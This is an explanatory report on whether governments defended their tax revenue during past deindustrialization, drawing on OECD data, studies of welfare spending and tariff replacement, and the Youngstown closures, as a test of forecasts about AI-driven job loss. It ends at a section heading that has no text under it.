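# Did governments act to protect their tax base during past deindustrialization?

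## What is the forecast, and how can past industrial decline test it?

A government's tax base is the incomes, spending, property and profits it can tax. When an industry shrinks, part of that base can shrink too. Laid-off workers pay less income tax and spend less, and the owner of an empty factory owes less property tax. This has happened in most rich countries since the 1960s, as the share of workers in manufacturing and mining has fallen, a change economists call deindustrialization.

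Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to take over a large part of paid work. Some of them are reassured by the idea that governments will act as wages disappear, because governments depend on taxing them. Past industrial decline is the closest thing to a test of this forecast, since governments then also relied largely on taxes from workers, and millions of those workers lost their jobs.

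### The forecast as a chain

The argument has four links, and it needs all of them:

1. AI displaces workers, and many of them do not find other jobs that pay as well.
2. The total of taxed wages falls, even if the economy grows, because the gains go to profits.
3. Tax revenue falls, while spending on benefits rises.
4. Governments intervene, and they do so because of the revenue.

Most of the published work concerns the middle of the chain. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues point out in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that most rich countries tax wages more heavily than profits. When AI replaces a worker, the worker's pay becomes profit, and the treasury collects less tax on it. If the profit belongs to a foreign company, the treasury may collect nothing. If customers get the gain as lower prices or free services, there is no income to tax. They simulated an average rich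 country over ten years under six scenarios. Total revenue was roughly flat in the best scenario and 15% lower in the worst, and the loss reached 28% once they added the cost of supporting displaced workers. They offer these numbers as illustrations, not predictions. Brookings, a Washington think tank, also warns that even modest displacement could strain public finances just when people most need a safety net.

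Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned that unemployment could reach 10 to 20%. Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* makes the cruder estimate that 20% unemployment could cut revenue from employment by around a fifth. That is probably too high, because some people are already out of work and Amodei was talking about entry-level office jobs, whose holders pay less income tax than their seniors. Other writers doubt that the tax base will shrink at all. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) argues that this would take a dramatic fall in workers' share of national income, lasting many years.

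The last link has had much less scrutiny, though all the hopeful parts of the forecast depend on it. The argument is roughly that politicians watch revenue closely and have a strong motive to act early, because if they let it fall for long enough, they are left with the options they like least, such as deep spending cuts, high inflation or default.

There is some evidence that governments act to protect their revenue. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, the economists Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) point out that US federal revenue has shown no trend relative to the size of the economy over the past six decades, and they credit policymakers with generally acting to keep it stable. The country lost millions of factory jobs during that period. But stable revenue does not show that the government protected the workers who had been paying taxes,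 since it could let their jobs go and tax something else. It is therefore much safer to forecast that governments will stay solvent than that they will hold back AI to do so, and workers can take much comfort only from the second forecast.

### The opposite prediction

Two works from 2025 start from the same view of government and reach a much darker forecast. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states have treated their citizens decently partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They forecast that if AI systems come to produce most of the economy's output, taxes on AI profits will supply most of the revenue, and governments will have less reason to educate people or listen to them. In the milder of their scenarios, tax revenue rises, so no budget crisis pushes anyone to act.

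Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare such a state to a rentier state, which lives on income from oil or minerals instead of taxes on its people. They write that states living on AI income "won't need to rely on people for revenue" and so will stop investing in them. Taxes on company profits made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They suggest that the curse has begun when revenue in other rich countries starts to look like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a token tax (a tax on the units of text that AI models process or produce), concludes that such laws have to pass before governments lose the incentive to pass them.

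The oil comparison is weaker than these works suggest. *Position* names Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Yet Drago and Laine quote research by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per head and left most of its people in misery. Norway is also on the list of rentier states. A state's source of income evidently does not determine how it treats its people. Drago and Laine accept that wanting to stay in power also gives rulers a reason to look after voters.

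Both camps assume that governments look after the people whose taxes they need, but they disagree about whether governments will keep needing those taxes. Past deindustrialization can test the shared assumption but not settle the disagreement, because no wave of factory closures ever freed a rich state from dependence on its workers. If governments let large numbers of taxpaying workers fall into financial ruin while still depending on their taxes, the hopeful forecast would be much weaker. The pessimists' case would also be weaker, though by less, since taxes would then explain less of the decent treatment that citizens used to get.

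### Who taxes what

Much depends on which government loses the money. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), from an organisation of mostly rich countries, sorts taxes by what they fall on. Its figures for 2023 cover all levels of government together:

| Share of all tax revenue, 2023 | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Personal incomes | 40.0% | 30.2% |
| Social security contributions | 23.5% | 19.1% |
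| Spending on goods and services | 16.6% | 30.2% |
| Property | 11.3% | 10.5% |
| Company profits | 8.6% | 9.7% |

Social security contributions, such as US payroll taxes and British national insurance, are payments that workers and employers make on wages. Together with personal income tax, they supply 63.5% of American revenue and 49.3% of British revenue. Britain relies more on taxes on spending, mainly value added tax, a type of sales tax that the US does not have.

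Some writers in the AI debate give higher American figures because they count only federal revenue. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) puts income and payroll taxes at $2,831 billion out of $3,320 billion in federal receipts between October 2025 and April 2026, which is 85%. That share overstates the dependence on wages, because individual income tax also falls on dividends, interest and gains from selling shares. Withheld taxes, most of which employers take out of pay, are a better guide. They came to $2,228 billion, or two thirds of federal receipts.

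Tax revenue is much more centralized in Britain than in the US. According to the OECD, the US federal government received 41.5% of all tax revenue in 2023, and the social security funds, which are also national, received another 23.5%. States received 20.5%, mainly from income and sales taxes, and local governments 14.5%, mainly from property taxes. In Britain, the central government and the national insurance system received more than 95%. Local councils received 4.8%, almost all of it from property taxes. Their share fell from 11.1% in 1975 to 3.7% in 1995, partly because a 1990 reform removed the tax on business premises from their control.

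When a British factory closes, the national treasury bears nearly all of the lost tax revenue, while an American closure also reduces state and local revenue. Only a national government can put a tariff on imports, and it can also borrow through a bad decade. Dynan and colleagues note that rules keep the day-to-day budgets of American states and towns close to balance. A town that loses its main employer therefore has to respond quickly, but it can do very little about the cause.

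### Four things a government can do

Faced with a declining industry, a government has four broad options, and it can combine them:

- Protecting jobs means keeping the threatened industry or its workers in place. A tariff on foreign steel that keeps domestic mills open is an example.
- Replacing revenue means letting the jobs go and collecting the money some other way, for instance by raising the sales tax after a car plant shuts.
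- Supporting the displaced means paying the people who lost their work, as when a government gives redundant miners an early pension.
- Tolerating the loss means doing none of these and living with lower revenue, more debt or fewer services. A town that closes its library and leaves its tax rates alone has chosen this.

The strong version of the forecast predicts the first option. Replacing revenue serves a treasury just as well but does nothing for the worker. Supporting the displaced costs money, so a government that cares only about its budget would keep that support small. Tolerating the loss is a real possibility with AI too. In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Dorrell that democratic governments might "tolerate dramatic shifts in the economy" if they thought it served some long-term interest.

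### Five questions for each case

A past case supports the forecast only if the answers to these questions line up:

1. Did revenue fall?
2. At which level of government did it fall?
3. Did officials know?
4. Did they act?
5. Was revenue their reason?

If a government's revenue never fell, its inaction does not test the forecast, because it had no loss to react to. If a town lost revenue but the national government did not, the forecast would predict national inaction, and the evidence is in how the town responded. Officials must also have noticed the loss to respond to it, and slow declines are easy to miss in a growing economy. On AI, Transformer judges that tax changes are unlikely until the disruption appears in the data or political upheaval forces governments to act.

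Motive is the hardest question, because many actions raise money whatever their purpose. US customs duties, for example, rose from $59 billion in one October-to-April period to $190 billion in the next, according to CBO. Those receipts alone don't show whether the government wanted to protect factories, fill a budget gap or put pressure on foreign governments. Protecting factories and raising revenue can also conflict, because a tariff high enough to shut out every import raises nothing.

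The same problem will arise with taxes on AI. In Project Syndicate's *Will AI Mean Higher Taxes?*, the economist Dambisa Moyo expects that governments may have to raise taxes on wealth and company profits to soften job losses and prevent unrest. A government that did so would collect more revenue, and an observer might conclude that it was protecting its tax base even if it acted out of fear of unrest. Some proposals have nothing to do with revenue. The US senator Josh Hawley has called for a ban on self-driving cars and trucks, arguing, in words Dorrell quotes, that they would be "terrible for working people".

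Papers that officials wrote for each other are better evidence of a revenue motive than speeches, since a minister may talk about jobs while worrying about the deficit, or the reverse. Timing also matters, because a measure that follows a budget shortfall is more suggestive of a revenue motive than one that follows a strike or comes just before an election. If a government spent far more to keep an industry open than closure would have cost it in lost taxes and added benefit payments, it had some motive besides revenue. If it closed an industry even though closure cost the treasury money, other concerns outweighed revenue. None of this evidence is conclusive, and officials often have several reasons at once, so it is useful to ask whether they would have done the same if revenue had held up.

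### The scale of the decline

The decline of American manufacturing was large enough to be a serious test of the forecast. Manufacturing provided roughly a third of American jobs outside farming in the early 1950s and about 9% by 2010. For much of that time, the share dropped because other kinds of work grew faster, while the number of factory workers hardly fell. Bureau of Labor Statistics payroll data show that factory employment peaked at about 19.5 million in 1979 and was still about 17.3 million at the start of 2000. It then fell by about a third, to about 11.5 million in early 2010.

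British factories employed around 9 million people in the mid-1960s and about 2.5 million by 2010. Coal mining lost a larger share of its jobs. British mines employed some 700,000 people in the 1950s, and the last deep coal mine closed in December 2015. American coal mines had more than 800,000 workers in the early 1920s and have had fewer than 50,000 in recent years.

The American collapse after 2000 overlaps with the China shock, economists' name for the rapid growth of Chinese manufactured exports from the 1990s to about 2010 and its effects on workers elsewhere. China's share of the world's manufactured exports rose from about 2% in 1991 to nearly 19% in 2013, and the country joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and three co-authors estimated in 2016 that the US lost between 2 and 2.4 million jobs to competition from Chinese imports from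 1999 to 2011. Their total includes jobs outside manufacturing, so Chinese imports explain less than half of the fall in factory employment. Automation and two recessions also contributed. Britain had lost most of its factory jobs before Chinese goods arrived in large quantities.

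## Did deindustrialization shrink national tax revenue?

No, rich countries collect a larger share of GDP in tax now than they did before their factories closed. Taxes at all levels of government averaged 24.9% of GDP across OECD countries in 1965 and 34.1% in 2024, the highest average on record. The OECD (2025) attributed the rise from 2023 to 2024 mainly to taxes on labour. Meanwhile, factory work fell from more than a quarter of jobs to about 8% in the United States, from about a third to less than a tenth in Britain, and from more than a third to less than a fifth in Germany.

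| Total tax revenue as a share of GDP | 1965 | 2000 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average | 24.9% | 32.9% | 34.1% |
| United States | about 24% | 28.3% | 25.6% |
| Britain | about 30% | 32.7% | 34.4% |
| Germany | about 32% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

Factory closures are probably not the main reason the American ratio fell after 2000, even though factory employment collapsed at the same time. The ratio was back at 28.0% in 2022, with millions fewer factory workers than in 2000, and then dropped to 25.6% in a single year when factory employment barely changed. Share prices and tax cuts affect American revenue much more than factory payrolls do.

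So the forecast's third link, falling revenue, did not hold for countries as a whole. Inaction by national governments is therefore weak evidence against the forecast, because they had no fall in total revenue to respond to. The result also raises the question of how countries could lose so many jobs without a fall in revenue.

### How much tax the lost jobs paid

Part of the answer is that the loss was small next to a national budget. Take the high estimate of American jobs lost to Chinese imports between 1999 and 2011, which is 2.4 million. Suppose that all of them were factory jobs paying about $44,000 a year, that 30% of that pay went in tax, and that none of the workers ever found another job:

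2.4 million × $44,000 × 30% ≈ $32 billion a year

Federal receipts in 2011 were about $2.3 trillion, so the loss comes to about 1.4% of them.

These assumptions all exaggerate the loss. Some of the 2.4 million jobs were outside manufacturing, and many of the workers found other work, though often for less money. A 30% tax rate is too high for the federal government alone. A single worker earning $44,000 in 2011 owed about 11% in federal income tax, and payroll taxes took another 13%, counting the employer's half. The loss built up over twelve years, growing by less than $3 billion a year, whereas the recession cut federal receipts by more than $400 billion in 2009 alone.

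The conclusion holds under less generous assumptions. Factory employment fell by about 5.8 million between 2000 and 2010, from all causes. The same calculation for all of those jobs gives about $77 billion, or 3.3% of receipts. If each of the 2.4 million displaced workers had also drawn $15,000 a year in benefits, lost revenue and benefits together would have come to about $68 billion, or 3% of receipts. A treasury can lose that much without any official treating it as a crisis. The towns where those workers lived faced a much larger loss relative to their budgets.

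### What filled the gap

Service jobs did most of the work. In Iversen and Cusack (2000), in *The Causes of Welfare State Expansion*, two political scientists counted how many farm and factory jobs 16 rich countries lost between 1962 and 1993, and how many service jobs they gained. The figures are percentage points of the working-age population:

| 1962–93 | Farm and factory jobs lost | Private service jobs gained | Government service jobs gained |
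|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 countries | 16.0 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| United States | 5.3 | 13.3 | 3.5 |
| Britain | 15.6 | 10.4 | 1.1 |
| Germany | 15.4 | 7.0 | 4.2 |

On average, new service jobs almost exactly replaced the lost jobs. The US gained more than twice as many private service jobs as it lost on farms and in factories. Britain and Germany gained too few to make up for their losses, and the share of working-age people without work rose by 4 to 5 percentage points in each. Sweden lost 17.7 percentage points of employment on farms and in factories and gained only 2.9 in private services, but its government created service jobs that added another 14.4.

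These jobs do not all help public finances equally. A cleaner hired by a private firm is a new taxpayer, but when the state hires a nurse, it pays the wage it taxes and so needs more revenue from elsewhere. The new jobs also did not necessarily go to the people who had lost the old ones. Iversen and Cusack cite research finding that much of the shift came from young people starting out in services while older factory workers retired early. The tax base therefore recovered without the displaced workers having to recover too, and a government that cared only about revenue had little reason to notice whether they did.

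Value added tax (VAT) also helped, but most of its growth replaced older taxes on spending. In the average OECD country, VAT grew from 0.7% of GDP in 1965 to 6.8% in 2023, while all taxes on goods and services together grew only from 9.4% to 10.4%. VAT is still useful to a country that is losing its factories because it taxes what people buy, wherever it was made. A television from China brings in as much British VAT as one from Wales at the same price.

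Social security contributions grew far more, from 4.5% of GDP to 8.8%, which accounts for almost half of the total increase in tax revenue between 1965 and 2023.

### Automatic growth and deliberate tax rises

If revenue held up by itself, governments did nothing to defend it. If they raised tax rates, they were replacing revenue. Both happened.

The automatic part was largest before the 1973 oil shock. Incomes were growing quickly, and a progressive income tax takes a larger share of income as people move into higher brackets, even if the law doesn't change, an effect economists call fiscal drag. After the mid-1970s, growth slowed and unemployment rose, and the OECD judges that this limited how much governments could raise. The average tax take still grew by 2.9 points of GDP between 1975 and 1985, because European governments raised more to pay for social security and control their deficits.

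The types of tax that grew roughly show how much of the increase over the whole period was deliberate. Social security contributions are mostly a flat percentage of wages, so fiscal drag hardly affects them. Their share of GDP nearly doubled while wages did not grow as a share of GDP, so governments must have raised the rates, raised the ceiling on the wages that count, or made more people pay. This suggests that close to half of the increase was deliberate. The estimate is a little high, because several countries that rely heavily on contributions, such as Czechia, only entered the average in the 1990s. Personal income tax, the main tax that fiscal drag raises, added just 1.4 points. Drag produced more than that, but after the mid-1980s many governments gave some of it back by cutting tax rates.

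Governments deliberately raised tax rates by large amounts. The combined US payroll tax on workers and employers rose from 7.25% of wages in 1965 to 15.3% in 1990. German social insurance contributions rose from about a quarter of gross pay in the mid-1960s to about 42% in 1998. Britain introduced VAT at 10% in 1973 and now charges 20%.

The reasons governments gave for raising taxes had little to do with factories. The US Congress brought forward payroll tax rises in 1983 because the fund that pays state pensions was about to run out of money. Britain nearly doubled its main VAT rate in 1979 to pay for income tax cuts, and raised it again in 1991 to reduce an unpopular local tax. Ageing populations would have pushed contributions up even if no factory had closed. These governments did protect their revenue, as forecast, but by taxing people who still had jobs rather than by keeping factories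 open.

Governments borrowed to cover much of the spending that taxes did not. Borrowing doesn't add to tax revenue, but it lets a government pay for more pensions and benefits without raising taxes to match. US federal debt held by the public grew from about a quarter of GDP in 1980 to about 100% in 2025. Tax cuts, wars, recessions and the pandemic account for much of that increase, and how much deindustrialization contributed is unknown. According to the OECD's *Governments reforming tax systems to boost growth* (2026), public debt has risen sharply across its members, but the steps governments took in 2025 to raise more revenue were generally modest.

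### The cost on the spending side

Deindustrialization seems to have raised spending more than it cut revenue. The main evidence comes from the same study by Iversen and Cusack, who followed 15 OECD countries annually from 1961 to 1993. They measured transfers (cash payments such as pensions and unemployment benefit) and civilian government consumption (public services such as schools and hospitals) as shares of GDP.

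Their measure of deindustrialization is 100 minus the percentage of working-age people employed in farming or manufacturing. They asked whether spending rose when this number rose, holding constant trade, the openness of capital markets, which parties governed, voter turnout and the strength of unions. They also removed spending that rises mechanically, for instance because more people are old or out of work. Leaving out those other factors, the model is:

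change in spending = a + b × (last year's spending) + c × (last year's deindustrialization) + d × (this year's change in deindustrialization)

The value of b is negative, so spending drifts back toward a normal level after a shock. Deindustrialization changes that level, and the lasting effect of one extra point is c divided by −b. For public services, c is 0.031 and b is −0.051, so each point of the working-age population that left farms and factories raised spending by about 0.6% of GDP in the long run. The reported effect for transfers is about 0.4% of GDP, although the published coefficients imply something closer to 0.65%.

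At the reported rates, Germany's loss of 15.4 points would eventually add about 15% of GDP to public spending, and the American loss of 5.3 points would add about 5%.

They explain it through skills. A machinist who loses a job at one car plant can move to another, but most factory skills are of little use in a shop or a care home. In many countries the worker's health insurance and pension also depend on the employer or the industry. Only the state can insure people against having to move from industry to services, so voters ask it to. Left-wing and right-wing governments both increased transfers, but in the long run a typical left-wing government spent about 2% of GDP more on public services than a typical right-wing one. Of the four options, these governments were supporting the displaced, and the likely motive was votes rather than revenue.

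This finding contradicted a popular theory. The economist Dani Rodrik had argued in 1998 that countries that trade more have bigger governments, because world markets are turbulent and voters want protection from them. The correlation is real, and Iversen and Cusack found it in their own data. But they doubted that trade was the cause, for three reasons:

- Trade did not seem to make work riskier. Across 16 countries between 1970 and 1993, output, wages and employment were no more volatile in the manufacturing sectors that exported most. They were no more volatile in manufacturing than in private services that nobody trades across borders.
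- Once they controlled for deindustrialization, more trade did not lead to lasting increases in either kind of spending. For public services the effect was slightly negative.
- Trade did not seem to explain deindustrialization either. The countries that lost most farm and factory jobs were those that had most of them in 1962 (a correlation of 0.85), while openness to trade hardly mattered (0.17). They put the losses down to rising productivity and to richer consumers spending more of their money on services.

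Iversen, in *The Dynamics of Welfare State Expansion*, adds that people fear losing their whole line of work more than a short spell of unemployment between similar jobs.

This does not fully settle the dispute. Rodrik's sample included many poor and undemocratic countries, where the argument about voters may not apply, so the two sides were partly describing different places. The data also end in 1993, before most of the growth in Chinese exports, so the finding that imports from poor countries eliminated few jobs does not carry over to the 2000s. The main model gives each country its own baseline but does not control for changes common to all countries in a given year. Spending and deindustrialization both rose in nearly every country over this period, so the estimate could partly reflect something else that was rising everywhere, such as the cost of medicine. The link between lost industrial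 jobs and higher spending is probably real, but its estimated size is somewhat doubtful.

### Who paid the higher taxes

As government spending rose over this period, the tax burden shifted toward workers. In *Globalization and Factor Income Taxation*, Bachas, Fisher-Post and colleagues (2023) built a database of effective tax rates for 155 countries, starting in 1965 where records allow. An effective rate is the tax a government collects on a type of income divided by the total amount of that income, so it reflects loopholes and evasion, which the official rate does not.

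They count taxes on company profits, property and wealth as taxes on capital, and social security and payroll taxes as taxes on labour. Personal income tax falls on both, so they start by assigning 85% of it to labour and 15% to capital, based on American data, and then adjust the split for each country's tax rules.

In high-income countries, the effective tax rate on capital fell from close to 40% in the decades after the Second World War to about 30% in 2018. In the US it fell from more than 40% in the 1960s to 25%. Bachas and colleagues found in an earlier version of their work that the worldwide rate on labour had risen by 10 percentage points since the 1960s, while the rate on capital had fallen by 5.

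This is compatible with the OECD's figures, in which taxes on company profits rose from 2.1% of GDP in 1965 to 3.8% in 2023. A lower rate on a larger amount of capital income can bring in more money, and capital is also subject to other taxes, such as those on property.

The usual explanation is competition between countries. A company can move its factory or its money, but most workers stay where they are, so governments cut taxes on what can leave. Bachas and colleagues found some support for this in rich countries, where more trade went with higher taxes on labour and unchanged or lower taxes on capital. But in developing countries, the effective tax rate on capital doubled from about 10% in the 1990s to 20% in 2018, partly because trade moved production into larger firms, which are easier to tax. In China it tripled, from 10% to 30%. The pattern also appears in the 2024 version of the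 paper, *Capital Taxation, Development, and Globalization*.

This evidence has two limits. The method assumes that whoever hands over a tax also bears it, whereas companies may pass on a profits tax by paying lower wages. And the research concerns trade, so it does not establish that governments raised labour taxes because factories closed. Even so, it counts against the expectation that governments turn to taxing capital as soon as labour income is threatened. For half a century, rich countries lost industrial jobs and taxed the remaining wages more heavily, which they could do because there were still plenty of wages to tax.

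### How fast governments replace a lost tax

The loss of tariff revenue is a better test of how quickly a state can rebuild its revenue than industrial decline, which left no clear gap in the national total. Many governments once relied on taxing imports and lost much of that money when they opened up to trade. In *Tax Revenues and the Fiscal Cost of Trade Liberalization, 1792-2006*, Cagé and Gadenne (2018) identified 99 episodes across 130 countries in which revenue from trade taxes fell by at least 1% of GDP without a fall in imports. They then measured how long total tax revenue took to return to its earlier share of GDP.

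These governments' trade tax revenue fell by an average of 2.9% of GDP, or about 17% of all tax revenue, over 12 years. That is roughly fourteen times the American loss of about 0.2% of GDP in the worked example above.

In about half of the episodes, total revenue never fell, because revenue from other taxes grew at least as fast as tariff revenue shrank. In 55%, it was back to its old level within five years. The 18 episodes between 1945 and 1969, 16 of them in countries that are rich today, had the best outcomes. Revenue never fell in 13 of them and eventually recovered in the other five. Since 1970, rich countries have had only two episodes, and revenue fell in neither. Developing countries had 65 over the same period, and in about a third of those, the lost revenue had not come back by the end of the data.

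Whether tariff cuts shrink total revenue seems to depend on whether a government already has the machinery to tax something else. A customs officer at a port can collect a tariff, but an income tax needs records of what millions of people earn. In 1842, customs duties supplied more than a third of Britain's tax revenue when the prime minister, Robert Peel, cut tariffs across the board. He brought back the income tax and collected it through a bureaucracy that dated from the Napoleonic Wars. The tax raised more than he expected, and total revenue did not fall. Chile also introduced an income tax in the 1920s, shortly before its tariff revenue dropped. Many of the developing countries that cut tariffs after 1970 had no such system ready. Cagé and Gadenne also tested whether pressure from the International Monetary Fund was to blame, since it often made lower tariffs a condition of its loans.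 They found little sign of it, as about 57% of the countries whose revenue fell had IMF loans, compared with 56% of those whose revenue held up.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Tax revenue tends to grow as countries get richer, so some of these recoveries would have happened anyway, as the two economists acknowledge. Governments also usually chose to cut their tariffs and knew roughly when the money would go, whereas deindustrialization does not follow a schedule. Still, the evidence shows fairly clearly that rich countries can replace a lost tax worth several percent of GDP, often within five years, without bringing back the tariff.

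Governments rarely prepared for the loss in advance. Only about 7% of the episodes followed a three-year rise in total tax revenue large enough to cover it. Part of the hopeful forecast about AI is that politicians will see a revenue problem coming and act early, but few governments did so in these episodes, even though they were usually about to cause the loss themselves.

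## What happened to the budgets of towns that lost their industry, and what could they do?

Towns that lost their industry generally collected less tax than they otherwise would have, and most responded by cutting services. National governments made up for the lost tax on factory wages by taxing service workers wherever they lived, but a steel town could tax only what lay inside its boundary.

### How a closure reaches the town budget

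The town first loses the taxes the company paid on its buildings and machinery and, in some states, on its payroll. Laid-off workers then spend less, so local shops bring in less sales tax. House prices fall more slowly, as fewer people want to buy a home in a place without work, and some years later assessors lower the values on which property tax is based. The town cuts bus routes, road repairs or teachers. Residents who can sell their homes and find work elsewhere start to leave, which makes the remaining houses harder to sell.

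When a town loses residents, its costs don't shrink to match. A street with half its houses empty still needs the same length of sewer and the same snow ploughing, and the empty houses attract thieves and arsonists.

American towns are badly exposed when industry leaves because they raise most of their own money. Feler and Senses (2017), in *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods*, calculated that local governments raised about 61% of their revenue themselves and got the other 39% from other governments, mostly the states. Property tax made up about 80% of local taxes.

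### Youngstown after 1977

On 19 September 1977, the Youngstown Sheet and Tube company announced that it would close most of its Campbell Works in Campbell, Ohio, a city of about 12,000 people next to Youngstown. About 4,200 union workers lost their jobs.

Officials knew at once that the budget would suffer. Five months later, the mayor, Rocco Mico, told a visiting television crew that Campbell would lose about $1,240,000, or roughly $100 per resident. He said the company paid 65 to 70% of the city's taxes. The transcript, in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The Domino Effect of Plant Closures in the Rust Belt* (1978), also includes a baker who had lost the steelworkers' doughnut orders and a grocer who planned to go home to Yemen after 24 years. Federal payments to workers displaced by imports were supporting many families, but that money did not go to the city.

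The wider area recovered surprisingly fast. Two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Bagshaw and Schnorbus, in *The Local Labor-Market Response to a Plant Shutdown*, reported in January 1980 that total employment around Youngstown had passed its earlier peak within a year. They drew on a survey of the laid-off workers taken about six months after the shutdown:

- 1,300 to 1,500 had found other work, though not always comparable or permanent work.
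- About 1,000 had taken early retirement.
- 400 to 600 had moved to another area.
- 1,200 to 1,500 were still looking.

Much of the new work was at a General Motors (GM) car plant in nearby Lordstown. A Campbell steelworker who got a job there could keep his house and still shop in Campbell, but GM paid its property tax elsewhere. The area's recovery therefore probably helped Campbell's residents much more than its budget.

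The clergy of the valley led the effort to save the mill itself. Their Ecumenical Coalition wanted the workers and the community to buy and run it, and asked residents to put savings into a fund to show local support. The coalition's adviser, the economist Gar Alperovitz, said the plan needed $150 to $200 million in federal loan guarantees, according to Macmillan's *Sources for America's History*. He expected a profit margin of 10 to 14%. The Commerce Department's Economic Development Administration rejected the request, the Catholic magazine Commonweal reported, and Mahoning History's *Remembering Black Monday* (2007) attributes the buyout's failure largely to that refusal.

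The plan might well have failed even with the guarantees. The valley had no access to a waterway, its railways were in poor repair, and the American steel industry was about to shrink. The case is still useful because it shows how little revenue the federal government had at stake in a closure that left a large gap in Campbell's budget. At the time of the survey, about 2,350 of the laid-off workers had retired or were still looking for a job. If each had earned $18,000 and paid a quarter of it in federal tax, the closure cost the federal government about $11 million a year, out of receipts of about $400 billion.

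Another company, Jones & Laughlin, announced that it would shut the Brier Hill Works by the end of 1979, eliminating another 1,200 jobs, according to The New York Review of Books. U.S. Steel then said it would close two more mills, which employed 3,500 people. The valley lost 50,000 jobs within five years of the Campbell announcement, according to the journalist Vince Guerrieri. Youngstown once had more than 150,000 residents and now has fewer than 65,000. The Cleveland economists' good news came too early, because the area could absorb one closure, especially with a car plant hiring nearby, but not several.

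### What Chinese imports did to local budgets

Youngstown is famous because it is an extreme case. Feler and Senses offer a better guide to what usually happens. They compared 722 commuting zones (groups of counties in which people both live and work) from 1990 to 2007. The zones cover the whole mainland United States, and for each one they added up the finances of every city, county and school district.

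They needed a measure of how hard Chinese competition hit each place, and used this one:

exposure = sum over all industries of (zone's share of US jobs in the industry × growth in US imports from China in that industry) ÷ number of workers in the zone

A zone with a tenth of the country's toy workers is assigned a tenth of the growth in toy imports, divided by the zone's total number of workers. Providence, Rhode Island, which made toys and costume jewellery, had very high exposure to imports by this measure. Washington and Orlando, which depend on government and tourism, had very little.

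Comparing towns on this measure alone could mislead. If Americans start buying more furniture, both imports and local sales go up, and imports look harmless. To avoid this problem, Feler and Senses used an instrument, a stand-in that moves with Chinese competition but should have no other connection to an American town's fortunes. They combined the growth in other rich countries' imports from China in the same industries with each zone's mix of jobs a decade earlier. A surge in Danish purchases of Chinese furniture probably reflects changes in China rather than events in North Carolina.

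The instrument would fail if something else hit the same industries in all rich countries at once. The 2013 paper that introduced it tested for shared changes in demand and found that these did not explain the results, but it could not rule out shared changes in technology, such as automation. It argued that China's own reforms were the more likely cause, because China's exports grew much faster than those of other poor countries.

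Feler and Senses then related changes in each zone's finances to its exposure, controlling for the zone's starting share of factory jobs, its workers' education and several other traits. The table gives the working paper's estimates of the effect of an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker. That is roughly the gap in exposure between zones at the 25th and 75th percentiles from 2000 to 2007.

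| Outcome | Difference from a less exposed zone |
|---|---|
| Average household income | −1.5% |
| Median house value | −5.4% |
| Locally raised revenue per resident | −2.9% |
| Transfers from other governments | no significant change |
| Total revenue per resident | −1.9% |
| Total spending per resident | about −1% |
| Public welfare spending | −7.7% |
| Public housing spending | −6.8% |
| Public transport spending | −2.4% |
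| Education spending | −0.9% |
| Police, fire and other public safety spending | no change |
| Property crime | +3.5% |

House values fell far more than incomes, which is a problem for governments that rely on property tax. About half of the lost tax revenue was property tax, and the rest was mostly taxes on sales, incomes and vehicles.

Towns made their deepest cuts to services for poor people, while the number of poor people was rising. Police budgets held up, but theft and burglary increased along with unemployment and poverty, though violent crime did not. Schools had a little less money and about 0.2 more pupils per teacher, perhaps partly because teenagers with poor job prospects stayed in school longer.

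These effects are all relative. After inflation, revenue per resident in the average zone rose from $2,567 in 1990 to $3,871 in 2007, and it rose more slowly in the quarter of zones hit hardest by Chinese competition. A typical exposed town had less money for services than it would otherwise have had. That shortfall is much harder to see than a falling budget, so officials could easily have missed it.

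The gap was still large in the worst places. Between 2000 and 2007, Chinese imports grew by $4,310 per worker in the most exposed quarter of zones and by $243 in the least exposed. If the effects scale in proportion to import growth, the most exposed quarter ended up with nearly 8% less revenue per resident. The equivalent national loss was 1.4% of federal receipts, on assumptions that exaggerated it. Some towns lost much more than the zone-wide figure, which averages places like Campbell with suburbs that were doing fine.

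The findings have held up well. Places later hit hard by competition from China had not already been cutting their spending in the 1980s, so the cuts do not look like the continuation of an older decline. *A Replication of "Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods"* (Wang, Spreen and Yang, 2022) rebuilt the sample in different ways, dropped the statistical weights and got broadly the same results. It also found that much of the fall in spending was on fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, and that exposed governments saw larger declines in their cash and investments. Towns put off investment and ran down their savings. Both are ways of tolerating the loss that voters may not notice for years, but neither can continue indefinitely.

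### Why state and federal money did not fill the gap

States and the federal government could have replaced the lost revenue, but on average their transfers did not change. Those transfers were 39% of the budget, so a 2.9% fall in locally raised revenue reduced total revenue by 1.9%.

Feler and Senses attribute this to how transfers work. Formulas allocate much of the money by population and poverty rates, measured at each census, and do not include a town's lost revenue. Exposed zones did not lose many people, and changes in poverty rates affect transfers only after a delay. Grants for schools or highways also come with restrictions, so a town can't use them to keep its buses running.

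The imports that hurt a town often hurt the rest of its state too, with a correlation of 0.42 between the two kinds of exposure. When Feler and Senses accounted for this in their model, they found that a town's transfers fell substantially if its neighbours were also in trouble. State aid therefore worked as insurance for a single unlucky town in a healthy state, but it failed where a whole state depended on factories.

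The federal government did not have this weakness, since it taxes the whole country, but it supplied only 8% of transfers to local governments. It mostly helped displaced workers directly, through benefits that replaced little of their lost pay.

### The jobs that came back after 2010

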